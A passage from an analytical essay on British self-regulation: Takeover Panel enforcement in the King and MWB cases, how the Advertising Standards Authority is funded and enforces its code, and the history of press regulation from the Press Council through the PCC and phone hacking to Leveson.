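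Banks and brokers can supply evidence as well as refuse service. King told the Executive that he had deleted his emails and could not recover them, but his broker, Cantor Fitzgerald, handed them over. The Hearings Committee thought that without them the Executive might well have been unable to prove that the men had acted together.

The case then went through every stage the Panel had, and several it had never used before.

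| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 June 2016 | The Executive tells King to offer 20p a share for the rest of the company |
| 5 December 2016 | The Hearings Committee upholds the ruling |
| 13 March 2017 | The Takeover Appeal Board dismisses King's appeal |
| 22 December 2017 | A Scottish court orders King to announce the offer |
| 28 February 2018 | Appeal judges uphold the order |
| 27 April 2018 | The Executive starts proceedings for contempt of court |
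| 25 January 2019 | A company linked to King's family makes a valid offer |
| October 2019 | The Panel cold-shoulders King for four years |

King had argued that he could not access the money, which belonged to family trusts. A company owned by one of those trusts announced the offer within about a month of the appeal ruling, but without the required proof of funds. The Committee concluded that he complied only when the courts left him no choice.

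It also found reasons for leniency. King had invested out of love for the club, and 20p seemed to be well below the market price for most of the period, so there was no clear evidence that other shareholders had lost much. The offer eventually lapsed because too few shareholders accepted it. The damage was mainly to the Panel's authority, because a bidder had ignored its final ruling for more than a year and a half.

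King was using his own money and wanted to do only one deal. Oxford Law Blogs' *Disciplining Outsiders in UK Takeover Transactions* (2019) argues that such a person has little reason to fear exclusion from future deals, and that the same is true of foreign investors who can hire advisers elsewhere. Armour and Skeel had also considered foreign investors but were more optimistic. They expected that the threat to advisers' authorisation would probably protect the Panel's authority, and they may be right about professional dealmakers. The repeated-game model in the previous section predicts this difference between professional and one-time bidders, because someone who plans a single deal puts almost no weight on future ones.

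### MWB, where legal powers came too late

The MWB case turned out worse for the shareholders, even though the Panel had statutory powers. MWB owned the Liberty department store and the Malmaison hotels. In January 2010 three of its senior managers used offshore companies and sham transactions to secretly raise their group's holding from about 29.7% of the votes to more than 50%, and they made no offer to the other shareholders. The largest of these, a Hong Kong investment fund, complained in December 2011, and MWB went into administration (a form of insolvency) less than a year later. The Executive did not bring its case to the Hearings Committee until December 2022.

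In July 2024 the Panel announced that it had cold-shouldered ten people. It also required the three managers to pay former shareholders 40p a share, up to about £33m plus interest. This was the first time the Panel had used its statutory power to order compensation. The managers did not pay, so the Panel went to the High Court (2024), which in November ordered them to pay £44.8m, including interest and costs.

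Two of the three were already bankrupt. The third had offered £2m over five years, which his wife would have paid, and told the judge he had no assets for creditors. The judge thought inability to pay should count for little, since otherwise people could arrange their finances to escape the rule.

Guinness compensated shareholders although the Panel had no statutory power to compel it, while the MWB managers failed to pay even after the Panel had gained that power. The offenders' circumstances probably explain more of this difference than the change in the law. Guinness was solvent and expected to stay in business, whereas MWB had collapsed and its managers had little left to lose.

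### Whether the Panel was ever voluntary

The Panel told the Court of Appeal in 1986 that its power came from consent. Its barrister argued that City firms had accepted common rules because they needed each other's confidence, and that Parliament had chosen to let them regulate themselves. On this view, courts could review only bodies that got their power from the state, however important a body's decisions were to the public.

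Datafin's barrister proposed looking at what the Panel did and what followed from its decisions. The Stock Exchange treated a member's breach of the Code as misconduct and could expel the member. It could also refuse to list a company's shares under statutory regulations. The government could act on a referral from the Panel.

The judges accepted the substance of this argument. They held that courts could review a body that performs public duties and has public sanctions behind it, if its power does not come only from the consent of the people it governs. The Panel met this test. The test has remained broad, and courts now ask whether a decision has a sufficient public "element, flavour or character". *Datafin Redux*, published on Administrative Law Matters, describes this formula as open to the charge of begging the question.

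The judges would use their power of review only after the bid because, as Donaldson reasoned, thousands of people trade on the assumption that the Panel's rulings are valid. A Panel decision would stay in force, "however wrong", until a court set it aside. The Panel lost its argument that the courts had no jurisdiction over it, but it gained a protection that few private bodies have, since a losing bidder could no longer expect a court to interrupt a live bid.

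Kershaw accepts that state powers were available to enforce the Code from the start but thinks they made no difference. He argued in 2015 that nobody had ever used them for this or was likely to, so firms could not have been obeying out of fear of them. But the Executive went to court against King two years later, and a power can go unused because it deters people, as Kershaw himself argues about cold-shouldering.

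The Panel was voluntary only for the City as a group. The City's leading firms chose to set up the system, under pressure from the Bank of England, and could probably have wrecked it. An individual broker had to follow the rules or risk expulsion, and a bidder from outside the City had never agreed to them. The state's powers mostly reached these bidders indirectly, through the licences and listings of the firms that served them. This was enough for almost everyone, but King's case suggests that it was not enough for a determined outsider with money, and that before 2006 the Panel might never have got him to make an offer.

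### What the 2006 Act changed

The Panel did not want statutory powers. The European Commission began working on a takeover directive in the 1980s, and the Panel opposed it for more than a decade. In 1987 it argued that legal rules would have to be either weaker than the Code or equally broad but impossible to relax when they were too harsh. It was more worried that companies would use lawsuits to delay bids. As late as 1999 it said that only "having no Directive at all" would remove this risk.

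Mukwiri is sceptical of that fear and suspects the Panel was mainly worried about losing control of policy. The British government sided with the Panel in the negotiations, and early drafts of the directive copied much of the Code. Mukwiri quotes the legal scholar Johnston, who thought this insistence on the British model was one reason the directive took so long to pass. The directive became law in 2004, and by 2005 the Panel was satisfied that the proposed British law would keep tactical lawsuits under control.

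Mukwiri found the change "hardly noticeable", because the Act reproduced the Panel's existing practices as closely as possible. The Panel still writes its own rules. Its latest proposals, which Baker McKenzie (2026) describes as "housekeeping", are due for comment by 2 October 2026. The Panel also still recruits from the firms it regulates. In March it named Sian Evans, Citigroup's head of UK mergers and acquisitions, as a deputy director general (Takeover Panel, 2026). The committee that judged King included people from Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and the fund manager M&G.

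The main practical difference is that the Panel, which almost everyone already obeyed, can now ask a court to enforce its rulings against the few who do not comply. It is known to have done so in only two cases, King and MWB.

### Kershaw's conditions, and the Code's critics

Kershaw lists five conditions for the Panel's success and doubts that another country could reproduce them:

- The state was willing to let the industry regulate itself.
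- Every important group joined, with the banks' interests and the Bank of England's pressure bringing them together.
- The Panel watched each deal closely and could exclude offenders.
- The most important players in the market made money from compliance.
- The Panel had the field to itself, with no rival regulator and with courts that deferred to it.

He compares the Panel with a takeover committee that Brazilian investors, banks and the stock exchange set up in the 2010s. The association of listed companies refused to join, apparently because the committee's version of the mandatory offer would have stopped controlling shareholders from selling their stakes at a premium. Brazil's securities regulator already oversaw takeovers. The committee's heaviest penalty was to withdraw its seal of approval from a company that had chosen to carry it. The comparison supports Kershaw's explanation, but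 Brazil lacked several of the conditions at once, so we cannot tell which mattered most.

The fifth condition has a drawback. In 2010 the American food company Kraft bought Cadbury after an initially hostile bid, and critics complained that British companies were too easy to take over. Roger Carr, Cadbury's outgoing chairman, raised the possibility of taking votes away from short-term shareholders during a bid, or of requiring more than a simple majority of shares for a bid to succeed. The Panel consulted and made modest changes. According to Kershaw, it never seriously reconsidered the rule that stops directors from frustrating a bid, and did not collect evidence on how the rule affects British companies.

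Kershaw thinks the Panel had its own reason to leave the rule alone. Without it, judges would decide which defences were lawful, and the Panel would lose control of the contest. He worries that a regulator may defend the rules that keep it in charge, whether or not they are good for the companies it regulates. This differs from the usual criticism of self-regulation, which is that the rules favour the industry. Critics of the Code have some grounds for saying that it favours investors and their bankers, but Kershaw's worry would apply even to a regulator independent of both.

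## Advertising: publishers that refuse adverts, a levy and a legal backstop

Advertisers need somewhere to place their adverts, so the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) relies on newspapers, poster companies and other media owners to refuse those that break the industry's code. The ASA worked this way for 26 years before it had a legal backstop. The arrangement is weaker online, where a company can publish claims on its own website.

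### The threat of 1974

Advertisers, agencies and media owners produced the 1961 code through the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which also set up the ASA. According to the ASA's history, the Molony Committee's reprieve depended on the new body's "continued quality and independence". The ASA's first members included a headmaster and a former Board of Trade official. A letter printed in Hansard (1962) predicted that media owners and advertisers would treat the members' views as "impartial and authoritative guides".

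By 1974 the ASA still had only ten staff and a budget of £50,000, which came from the Advertising Association, a trade body. The Labour Party had argued in 1972 for a National Consumers' Authority funded by a levy on advertising, and in 1974 Labour formed a minority government. On 2 May Shirley Williams, the new minister for consumer protection, told the industry's annual conference that it could not be judge and jury of its own code. John Methven, who ran the new Office of Fair Trading, told the same audience that hardly anyone had heard of the ASA and that it mostly examined adverts after publication.

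The Advertising Association's *Half a century of building more trust in advertising* calls the speeches a "wake-up call" and says the industry had to act fast to avoid statutory control. The ASA's *Countdown to our 50th anniversary* describes a gentler message, that a good code would not work unless the public knew enough to complain. Neither account mentions a bill, and a government without a majority might have struggled to pass one. But Labour had already published its proposal, so advertisers had reason to take the threat seriously.

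The industry borrowed Labour's idea of a levy on advertising. George Bogle of Reed Holdings proposed that the levy pay for the ASA instead of a state authority. A separate body to collect it, the Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Asbof), started on 1 January 1975, less than eight months after the conference. The ASA's council gained an independent chairman and eight lay members, who outnumbered its four advertising practitioners. In the levy's first year, the ASA's staff grew from 10 to 27. Complaints rose from 516 to 4,086, mainly because the levy also paid for adverts about the ASA.

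### A levy that hides who pays

Most large advertisers buy space through a media agency. The agency adds 0.1% to the invoice, or £1 on a £1,000 poster campaign, and passes the money to Asbof every quarter. According to the ASA's *Our funding*, neither the ASA nor Asbof knows which advertisers pay. Royal Mail collects a similar levy of 0.2% on direct mail.

Paying the levy is voluntary, but withholding it is a poor way to put pressure on the ASA. An advertiser angry about a ruling could tell its agency to leave the charge off, but it would save very little, the ASA would never find out, and the advertiser would still have to follow the code. The ASA would run short of money only if many advertisers refused together or the agencies stopped collecting. The ASA cannot favour its contributors because it does not know who they are. Newspaper proprietors had far more control over their regulators'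 money.

However, the levy is losing its reach. Online advertising now makes up about 75% of British advertising spending, according to the ASA's *2025 Financial Report*, and advertisers can buy it from a platform without an agency. The ASA's income in 2025 was £12.6m, including £11.1m through Asbof and its broadcasting counterpart and £1m from digital platforms through a European association. The ASA made a small loss for the third year running.

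In 2026 Asbof set up a taskforce to find a new funding model, and Google and Meta provided extra money in the meantime, according to the ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce*. These contributions lack the two features that made the levy safe, because the ASA knows who the contributors are and the withdrawal of either would hurt. The ASA also depends on the same companies to remove adverts. Its chief executive, Guy Parker, warned in the *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025* that the industry, including the platforms, "cannot take for granted their stake in their own regulation".

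### One complaint, from receipt to refusal

Suppose the mattress shop puts its back-pain claim in a newspaper, and a customer wants to complain. Under the ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*, the customer can complain for free but must normally do so within three months of the advert's last appearance. A rival mattress seller would first have to write to the shop and allow five working days for a reply.

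ASA staff weigh the likely harm against the work involved. They can close the case, send the shop advice, or settle informally if the shop promises to change the advert. If they open a formal investigation, the shop has seven working days to reply and must produce documents to support its claim. The abstract of a scientific study is not usually enough. Staff then draft a recommendation, both sides comment on it, and the ASA's council decides. The ruling stays on the ASA's website for five years.

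After an adverse ruling, the shop must promise in writing to change or withdraw the advert. If it does not, the case can go to a compliance team at CAP, which typically gives the shop another 24 hours. The team can then ask the newspaper to stop carrying the advert. CAP's member trade bodies have agreed to get their own members to apply the code, and media owners usually do this through their terms for accepting adverts (CAP's compliance procedures). The ASA also publishes "Ad Alerts" to warn media owners about particular advertisers (ASA, *Codes and rulings*).

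CAP can also require a repeat offender to submit its adverts for checking before publication. In the mid-1970s, hairpiece adverts already needed advance clearance, as did health-food adverts in some periodicals.

A newspaper loses money when it turns an advertiser away. If only one newspaper refused, the advertiser could go to a competitor. Because competitors apply the same code, the newspaper loses less by refusing and the advertiser has fewer places to go. The City's trade associations solved the same problem with cold-shouldering.

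The best evidence that this works on reluctant advertisers comes from formal investigations. The ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* gives an enforcement rate of 97% for these cases in the first half of 2025, up from 92% a year earlier. The ASA compiled the figure itself, but it is more informative about reluctant advertisers than a survey of all adverts, because most adverts come from firms that had no wish to break the rules.

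### A backstop that the ASA rarely uses

Until 1988 the ASA had no body to which it could refer an advertiser for legal action if the advertiser ignored its rulings and could still buy advertising space. The Control of Misleading Advertisements Regulations of that year let it refer persistent offenders to the Office of Fair Trading. New consumer-protection regulations replaced them in 2008, and Trading Standards took over the referrals in 2013. Camden council's service in London handled them first, and Buckinghamshire and Surrey took over in January 2019, according to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals leaflet*.

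The ASA decides whether to refer an advertiser to Trading Standards, which then decides independently whether to act (ASA, *Trading Standards referrals*). A minister told Parliament that Trading Standards can prosecute or negotiate undertakings, which are formal promises to stop (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*). The current arrangement rests on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and covers misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair advertising (ASA, *Case Handling Principles*). An advert that is only offensive would normally fall outside it.

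The ASA calls referral "a last resort and rarely needed" but gives no yearly total. *Received an adverse ASA decision*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, says that action by Trading Standards or the Competition and Markets Authority after a ruling "has not been a significant worry for most advertisers". Losing the money already spent on a campaign worries them more.

The backstop may nonetheless deter the few advertisers who would otherwise never comply. But the ASA recovered from its crisis in 1975, thirteen years before it had a backstop. Money, lay members and publicity did more to help it recover than a threat of prosecution could have.

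The backstop has also protected the ASA in court. Human-rights law allows restrictions on free expression only if they are "prescribed by law", and a company selling health products argued that the ASA's rulings failed this test. In *Regina ex parte Matthias Rath B V* (2000) the High Court rejected this argument, holding that the codes had statutory authority behind them and that advertisers could know in advance which rules and penalties applied.

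### Television, and the rules on less healthy food

Broadcast advertising had been under statutory control since commercial television began in 1955. In 2004 Ofcom, with Parliament's support, contracted out its day-to-day regulation to the ASA. The industry created a second committee to write the broadcast code and a second board to collect a 0.1% levy on television and radio advertising. People could now complain to the ASA about adverts in any medium. A similar arrangement for video-on-demand followed in December 2009. If an on-demand service keeps showing adverts that break the code, the ASA can refer it to Ofcom, and Ofcom can fine the service.

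Television also has the strongest gatekeeper in British advertising. The four largest broadcasters own Clearcast, a company that checks adverts before they air. CMS's *Clearcast not subject to judicial review* says it is "almost impossible" to broadcast a television advert without Clearcast's approval. The ASA upheld complaints in 15 television rulings in 2025, which the ASA's *Consistency with Clearance Centres 2025 Review* puts at 0.03% of the adverts Clearcast saw in the previous year. The High Court has held that Clearcast is not a public body, so an advertiser cannot seek judicial review of a refusal, whereas the Takeover Panel's decisions have been open to judicial review since 1986.

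Since January 2026 the ASA has also administered Parliament's restrictions on adverts for less healthy food and drink. Companies may not pay for online adverts that show an identifiable less healthy product, and television and on-demand services may not show such adverts between 5.30am and 9pm. Businesses with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, as are adverts that promote a brand without showing such a product. CAP needed two rounds of consultation to work out the brand exemption, because lawyers found that the legislation did not clearly contain it. The government then delayed the start of the restrictions while it changed the law.

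Ofcom pays the ASA for some of this work. By July the ASA had published six rulings under the new restrictions, including bans on adverts by Mars and the restaurant chain Morley's (West, 2026, *ASA bans ads by Mars and Morley's under new HFSS rules*). In December it found Mars in breach again (Bhowmik, 2026, *Mars rebuked again by UK watchdog over HFSS ad rules*). The rules are new and honest mistakes are likely, but two breaches in one year by such a large company suggest that it was not very afraid of another ruling.

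### What the figures measure

The ASA resolved 40,119 complaints about 25,397 adverts in 2025, according to its *2025 complaints and cases in context*. It closed 22,220 of these cases without an investigation and dealt with 2,794 informally. Only 383, or 1.5%, went to a formal investigation, and the council upheld complaints at least partly in 279 of them. The ASA has become more selective about what it investigates, which its *2025 Independent Reviewer Report* mentions as a possible reason why fewer people now ask for a review of a ruling.

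Companies changed or removed 22,383 adverts in 2025 because of the ASA's work. Complaints led to action in only about 3,000 cases, so most of the changes probably came from the ASA's own searches. The *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2024* gives a total of 33,903 for 2024, with 94% coming from proactive work. The total depends heavily on which products the ASA decides to search for, so the fall of a third is weak evidence about whether advertisers behaved better.

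Compliance surveys are more useful, although their methods differ. The alcohol and influencer figures below come from the 2025 annual report, and the other two come from a law firm's summary, Gordons' *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025).

| Subject | What the ASA examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Nearly 6,000 paid online adverts from early 2025; AI screened them and experts reviewed those it flagged | 96% appeared to comply |
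| Influencers | A sample of flagged adverts from 509 Instagram and TikTok accounts | 57% followed the disclosure rules |
| Airlines | 140,000 adverts in April 2024, after rulings on airlines | Five broke the rules |
| Age-restricted products | 82,657 occasions on which a medium showed an advert | 133 wrongly targeted a simulated child or "neutral" user |

Experts looked only at the alcohol adverts that the software flagged, so any breach it missed counts as compliance. Despite the high average, 48% of adverts for alcohol-free drinks raised possible issues, often because they did not clearly state the alcohol content.

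Influencers, people who promote products to their followers on social media, did much worse. The rules require them to label paid posts clearly, for example with "Ad", but 34% of the adverts had no label at all. Compliance was even lower in 2021, at 35%, though that survey covered only Instagram.

### Adverts with no publisher to refuse them

The ASA has covered paid online adverts since 1995. By 2007 it was turning away nearly two-thirds of complaints about online advertising because they concerned companies' own websites. In 2011 it extended the code to those sites and to companies' social-media pages. This brought the mattress shop's website under the code, but the shop publishes the site itself, so no newspaper can refuse the advert. In 2024 unpaid online material, mostly on companies' own sites and accounts, made up 84% of the adverts that companies changed or withdrew.

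Paid online adverts do have a gatekeeper, the platform that carries them. Amazon Ads, Google, Meta, TikTok and Yahoo have volunteered to remove an advert quickly when CAP tells them that it clearly breaks the code. The ASA wants to make this arrangement more formal, and the law firm RPC, in its *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report*, expects the ASA to demand more of the platforms. But platforms carry far more adverts than newspapers do, and almost anyone can buy an advert on them. CAP estimates that many millions of adverts, perhaps billions, are online at any moment.

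Sellers based abroad are harder to deter. They are unlikely to fear a council service in the south of England, and a ruling against them may do them little harm if few of their customers read British news. Removal by the platform is probably the only penalty that matters to them, and it works only for adverts that need the platform.

The ASA built an Active Ad Monitoring system to find breaches before anyone complains. The system collects adverts from social media, search results and other websites, and uses AI to pick out those that may break a rule for staff to review. This makes advertisers who break the rules more likely to be penalised, but it does not increase the penalties. The system scanned nearly 60 million adverts in 2025, compared with an estimated three million in 2023. The ASA now spends 45% of its resources on proactive work, up from 5% in 2012.

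### Slow rulings and the search for a faster route

Methven's complaint that the ASA mostly examined adverts after publication still applies. The ASA aims to finish a formal investigation of a misleading advert within 115 working days, or 23 weeks. If the back-pain claim earns the mattress shop an extra £2,000 a week, the shop could make £46,000 before the ruling. The ASA does not fine the shop or take the money back, and customers who bought the mattress for their backs get nothing. A firm running a short campaign may have moved on to its next one before the ASA rules.

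The ASA replies that it now does a lot before and outside formal rulings. CAP's advisers answered 4,343 queries in 2025, and their advice presumably prevented many breaches. The ASA can also shorten its deadlines in urgent cases and tell an advertiser to withdraw an advert during an investigation, though four senior people, including a council member from the industry, must take part in the decision to order a withdrawal. Advice mainly helps firms that want to comply, and the ASA reserves these withdrawals for exceptional circumstances, so neither does much about the ordinary advertiser that profits from delay.

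When CAP's staff considered a breach clear-cut, they could speed up the process by asking a platform to remove the advert without a ruling from the ASA's council. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, one of the ASA's aims for 2026 was to refine CAP's procedures so that obviously irresponsible adverts were removed more quickly.

On 8 December 2026 the High Court ruled that CAP had no lawful authority to decide for itself that adverts broke the code and have them removed from Facebook (Young, 2026, *Advertising body CAP acted without lawful authority, High Court rules*). Tax Returned, which helps people reclaim overpaid tax, brought the case. It says it discovered in February 2024 that Meta had rejected its best-performing advert, which had run for about six years. CAP had reported the advert without warning the company or hearing its side. According to the company, CAP later admitted that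 the advert had never broken the code.

The judge objected that accepting CAP's argument would make one industry body the "rule-maker, interpreter, adjudicator and enforcer". She added that "longstanding practice" could not create a power with no legal foundation. CAP's current procedures, in place since January 2025, give most advertisers notice and a chance to respond, but they do not supply the missing legal authority.

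The judgment concerned CAP's powers, and the 2000 decision in favour of the ASA's own rulings may well still protect those rulings. The ASA could therefore try to take these decisions itself. That would be a lot of work for its council, which completed a few hundred formal cases in 2025, when companies changed or removed more than 22,000 adverts.

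## The press: publishers that could leave the body they paid for

No printer, wholesaler or advertiser had agreed to refuse a newspaper that broke the press code, in the way that newspapers refuse adverts that break the advertising code. The publishers that the press regulator criticised also funded it, and for most of its history they could leave at any time. The industry has replaced the regulator three times since 1953, each time under threat of a statute.

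### Reform under threat, 1949 to 1991

In 1949 a Royal Commission told the press to set up a General Council, with five of its 25 members from outside the industry. Publishers stalled. In November 1952 C.J. Simmons, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill to create a council by law, and the publishers soon agreed on a voluntary one with no outside members.

The Leveson Inquiry, the judge-led investigation that followed the phone-hacking scandal of 2011, traced a similar sequence through the next four decades.

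| Years | Pressure on the press | What the industry did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–53 | Simmons's bill | Set up the General Council of the Press | Lay members |
| 1962–63 | A second Royal Commission proposed a statute unless the press reformed within two years | Turned the General Council into the Press Council, with some lay members | A written code |
| 1972–73 | A government committee criticised the Press Council's record on privacy | Raised lay membership to half the number from the industry | Equal prominence for rulings against a newspaper |
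| 1977 | A third Royal Commission said a statute might be needed | Appointed a conciliator for complaints | A written code |
| 1990–91 | An official review gave the press 18 months to prove itself | Replaced the Press Council with the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) | Independent appointments |

Lord Brooke, the minister responsible for the press in the early 1990s, told the Inquiry that backbenchers' bills had done more than official reports to make the industry act. The record mostly supports him. The reports of 1972 and 1977 came with no bill and no deadline, and the Press Council rejected five of the twelve changes recommended to it in the 1977 report. The 1962 report had no bill behind it either, but it set a deadline, and the industry acted quickly.

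By the 1980s the Press Council had little authority left. The journalists' union left the Council in 1980. Sir Louis Blom-Cooper, the Council's last chairman, thought it failed because newspapers routinely undermined its rulings in their own pages. *The Sun* printed false stories about the singer Elton John and about Liverpool fans at the Hillsborough stadium disaster. In 1989 two MPs introduced bills to curb the press, and the government asked David Calcutt, a barrister, to review the system.

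### Calcutt's tribunal and the ministers who dropped it

In his June 1990 report, Calcutt found the Press Council slow and short of effective sanctions, and thought the public did not believe it was independent. He wanted to replace it with a new Press Complaints Commission, which would have 18 months to show that voluntary regulation could work. He said a statutory system should take over if newspapers flouted the Commission's code on a large scale, or if too few complied with its rulings.

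The PCC opened on 1 January 1991. Its first chairman, Lord McGregor, had led the third Royal Commission and knew the Press Council's faults well. Calcutt had asked for an independent appointments body, but McGregor chose the other members himself, and the industry kept control of the code.

In his second report, published in January 1993, Calcutt concluded that the PCC was "financed by the industry, dominated by the industry" and that its code favoured the press. He recommended a statutory Press Complaints Tribunal that could open investigations without a complaint and stop publication of material that broke the code. Even some of the press's harshest critics thought this went too far.

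Events soon supported Calcutt's side. That November the *Sunday Mirror* printed pictures of Diana, Princess of Wales, exercising at a private gym. When McGregor rebuked the paper, it left the PCC, though it later rejoined.

The government did not reply until 1995, when it refused to create the tribunal. John Major, then prime minister, told the Inquiry that his cabinet disagreed about what to do, his majority was shrinking and he had more urgent problems. Stephen Dorrell, one of the ministers responsible, said the government had "argued itself to a standstill". Major also said that the appointment of Lord Wakeham, a former cabinet minister, as the PCC's new chairman persuaded some Conservative MPs to wait.

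Ministers had reason to fear newspapers as well. David Mellor, who had warned the press that it was drinking in the "last chance saloon", left office after a run of stories about his private life. He later said his stance on press reform was to blame, though he accepted that the timing was a coincidence and some of the coverage was legitimate. Tony Blair told the Inquiry that as prime minister he had decided to manage the newspapers rather than confront them.

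A newspaper can end the career of a minister who proposes a law, which is a stronger threat than a chemical company's lobbying. The more ministers fear this, the less likely it is that a publisher's refusal to comply will bring legislation (q in the earlier model). It is hard to know how much this fear mattered in 1995, since a weak and divided government might have dropped a controversial bill anyway.

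After the Princess's death in 1997, Wakeham asked the new culture secretary, Chris Smith, to keep up the pressure on him because it would help him deal with editors and proprietors. The industry tightened its privacy rules. Smith thought newspapers behaved better for two or three years and then slipped back.

### How the PCC handled a complaint

Suppose a newspaper reported that a teacher had a criminal conviction, and the teacher complained that the report was false. According to the Leveson Inquiry's *Self-regulation of the press*, a PCC complaints officer would send the complaint to the editor and ask for a reply within seven days. The officer would then pass letters between the teacher and the newspaper. The PCC could not demand the reporter's notes, and neither side had to disclose a document that hurt its own case. The PCC could hold a hearing but never did. If it could not reconcile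 the two accounts, it sometimes declined to reach a conclusion.

If the PCC upheld a complaint, the newspaper was supposed to publish the PCC's critical ruling. The chairman could also write to the editor, or refer the editor to the publisher. The PCC could not fine anyone or enforce a ruling that a newspaper ignored.

The industry raised the PCC's money and appointed its chairman through the Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF), a body of senior executives. Working editors and executives wrote the code. Most of the PCC's members came from outside the press, but several were national editors, and the PCC's rulings could become precedents for those editors' own newspapers.

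PressBoF pointed out that it had never refused a request for more money. The Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and its effectiveness* accepted that, but adopted the view of Roy Greenslade, a journalism professor, that PressBoF had no need to interfere because the PCC's leaders already knew who paid them. An internal review in 2010 called the PCC "considerably underfunded", and it had only 16 staff. Baroness Buscombe, who chaired the PCC from 2009 to 2011 and had seen how the advertising levy worked, said nobody had micro-managed the ASA the way the PCC was micro-managed.

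The PCC did some things well. Its staff settled many complaints to the complainant's satisfaction and could pass a request for privacy to every newsroom within hours. Gerry McCann, whose daughter Madeleine had disappeared, said press photographers quickly stopped taking pictures of his younger children after he contacted the PCC. Two former chairs said editors hated adverse rulings, which may have encouraged editors to settle.

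But an angry editor could also threaten to leave. Buscombe said three had done so after rulings against them, though they disputed her account. The Takeover Panel never had this problem because a broker who defied it risked losing the right to trade.

### What the PCC was told about phone hacking

In January 2007 a court jailed Clive Goodman, the royal editor of the *News of the World*, and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator, for intercepting voicemail messages. The PCC opened an inquiry but did not interview Andy Coulson, the paper's editor at the time, because he had resigned. It asked his successor, Colin Myler, mainly about future precautions. In May the PCC reported finding no evidence that anyone else at the newspaper had known.

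Sir Christopher Meyer, then the PCC's chairman, wrote to PressBoF that the report had been well received, "effectively killing the case as an issue in Westminster and Whitehall".

On 9 July 2009 *The Guardian* revealed that the owner of the *News of the World* had paid a very large sum to settle a hacking claim by Gordon Taylor, who ran the footballers' union. The PCC wrote to Myler twice to ask whether the paper had misled it in 2007 and whether hacking was still going on. He replied that the paper still believed one rogue reporter was responsible.

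The PCC had good reasons to doubt Myler. A junior reporter had sent an email headed "for Neville" with a transcript of a hacked voicemail, which suggested that other staff knew. The judge who sentenced Mulcaire had referred to his dealings with others at the company, and Myler said he could not explain the remark. Taylor's solicitor, Mark Lewis, said a police officer had told him there might be up to 6,000 victims. But senior police officers said publicly that there had been only a handful.

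The PCC did not ask the newspaper for any documents. Its November 2009 report found no new evidence against anyone beyond Goodman and Mulcaire, and nothing to suggest that the newspaper had misled the PCC. It added that the *Guardian*'s stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing they were initially given". The *Guardian*'s editor, Alan Rusbridger, resigned from the committee that wrote the industry's code.

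Buscombe told the Inquiry that the PCC had faced an awkward choice, because people would have called it useless if it had done nothing. Leveson was unconvinced. The PCC could have admitted that it lacked the powers to investigate. It could also have asked for the documents and told the public if the newspaper refused, which needed no legal power.

The PCC did more harm by reporting that it had found nothing than if it had stayed silent. Politicians took the report as the result of a proper investigation, and calls for another one died down. David Cameron said he had relied partly on the PCC's reports when he decided to employ Coulson, who became his head of communications in Downing Street.

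In early July 2011 *The Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The PCC withdrew its 2009 report on 6 July, and two days later Cameron declared that it had failed. Ford and other companies had already pulled their adverts from the newspaper, whose owner closed it within a week. Advertisers could evidently punish a newspaper severely, but they were reacting to public disgust, and the PCC had no arrangement with them that could have prompted them to act earlier.

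### Northern & Shell leaves

The PCC lost one of its largest members in January 2011, six months before the scandal broke. Northern & Shell, Richard Desmond's company, published the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Star* and several magazines. It refused to pay its contribution, and the PCC stopped handling complaints about its titles. The company had left once before.

Its executives told the Inquiry that the PCC was a "club" run for other newspapers. They also resented Meyer's public criticism of Peter Hill, who had edited the *Daily Express* during its coverage of Madeleine McCann's disappearance. Leveson suspected some special pleading and personal bad feeling. But the satirical magazine *Private Eye* had refused to join for a similar reason. It thought the PCC was too close to parts of the press.

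The company saved its subscription and freed its editors from adverse rulings. It lost the PCC's help in settling complaints and whatever protection membership gave its reputation. Its titles could still follow the Editors' Code, and one of its editors said they did. The PCC had no penalty for leaving, so the first part of the expected loss from refusal, pL, was close to zero. Leaving made a statute slightly more likely, but every other publisher would have shared the burden of one.

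The PCC still covered at least 90% of the press after this departure, but a reader with a complaint about the *Daily Express* now had no outside body to go to, and every other editor could see that leaving had very few consequences. Leveson thought the PCC's leaders must have known the damage another large exit would do to them, and that a reasonable observer would suspect them of going easy on newspapers as a result. Lord Hunt, who took over the PCC in October 2011, agreed that a new system would immediately lose its credibility if a "big fish" such as Northern & Shell stayed out.

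Northern & Shell's exit did not destroy the PCC by itself. Politicians continued to work with the PCC until the phone-hacking revelations, and Leveson blamed its failure on weaknesses that had been there almost from the start. The exit mainly showed that a publisher could take advantage of those weaknesses without suffering for it.

### Leveson's remedy

The industry proposed to Leveson that publishers sign five-year contracts with a new regulator. The contracts would oblige them to pay and cooperate even during a dispute, so a publisher could not leave because of an unfavourable ruling. The Leveson Inquiry's *Analysis of the model proposed by the PCC and PressBoF* found two serious gaps. Publishers could weaken the system or leave when the contracts ended, and the plan gave a reluctant publisher little reason to sign.

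PressBoF had looked for another organisation that could put publishers outside the system at a disadvantage. One idea was to give press cards only to journalists whose employers had signed up to an ethical code. In July 2012 the association that runs the card scheme failed to reach the 75% majority it needed to adopt this. Leveson disliked the idea because it came close to licensing journalists and could punish a reporter for an employer's misconduct. Another suggestion was for the Press Association, the national news agency, to offer those publishers worse terms. That raised problems under competition law, and a publisher might have used another agency instead.

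In November 2012, Leveson recommended a regulator independent of both publishers and ministers, with no serving editors on its board and the power to fine. A separate recognition body would check every few years that the regulator met the required standard. Leveson proposed doing this through an Act of Parliament, but the main parties chose a Royal Charter, a document that the monarch issues on ministers' advice, because many MPs disliked the idea of a press law. The Charter of October 2013 led to the Press Recognition Panel, and politicians can amend the Charter only with a two-thirds majority in each House of Parliament.

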